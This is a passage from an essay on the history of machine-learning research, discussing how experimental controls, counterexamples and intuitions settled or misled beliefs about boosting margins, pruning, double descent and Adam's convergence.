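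Breiman later took the results of his algorithm arc-gv as a counterexample to the margin explanation of boosting, but Reyzin and Schapire showed that his comparison with AdaBoost had not isolated the effect of margins, because arc-gv had also built deeper trees.

A good control can settle more than a list of exceptions can, because it rules out alternative causes. Researchers in the 1990s could have trained small networks on random labels just by shuffling the list of labels. They had little incentive to, because the experiment is interesting only to someone who already suspects that the standard explanation is wrong. Frankle and colleagues' shuffled masks are another easy and revealing control.

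Controls can also create false beliefs. Li and colleagues ran a sensible control by retraining their pruned network from new random weights, but they may have used too little computation to train it. A careful reader in 2016 who trusted controls would have become more confident that small networks cannot learn well from scratch.

### Would only the experiment have settled it?

One can object that no general habit would have been enough. Every habit in the table has failed somewhere, and people found out where only by running the experiment or finishing the proof. Papert came close to this view. Years of work on perceptrons left him with a "deep respect for the extraordinary difficulty of being sure" what a computational system can do, yet he made his mistaken forecast about scaling in the same essay. Simon and colleagues write that people discovered today's training methods largely by trial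 and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They also point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a network, which makes experiments unusually easy to design and repeat. Researchers gain little by arguing in advance about a result they can easily test.

The objection is right about what settles a question, but it explains less well why the answers took so long. On variance in neural networks and on double descent, researchers had data for more than 25 years but lacked a reason to take them seriously. For Adam's convergence theorem and the two-state example, someone only had to doubt the claim long enough to look for a counterexample, and no experiment was necessary.

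The habits therefore seem more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting the result. This is also consistent with the poor accuracy of experts who predicted the outcomes of published comparisons, but it is still a judgement from selected cases. To test it, researchers would have to apply the habits to a list of current beliefs, record which beliefs the habits lead them to doubt, and count the false alarms as well as the successes.

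### Intuitions that held up

Many intuitions about learning were correct, but they get less attention because nobody had to retract them. Minsky and Papert correctly expected perceptrons to have trouble with connected figures, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams were largely right about why extra connections help training. Five of the six hypotheses that van Hasselt and colleagues made about deep Q-networks also held up.

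The old advice to limit the size of a model's weights also still holds. In linear regression, the right penalty removes the double descent peak and restores the old rule that more data helps. Statisticians are still right to distrust predictions far outside the range of the training data.

Some beliefs based on experiments survived large changes in technology. In 2013 researchers discovered *adversarial examples*, inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Much larger networks with different architectures have had the same weakness. From about 2016, several groups found that a network first trained on other data needs fewer labelled examples to learn a new task. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected networks to learn some tasks from just a few examples, as large language models now do.
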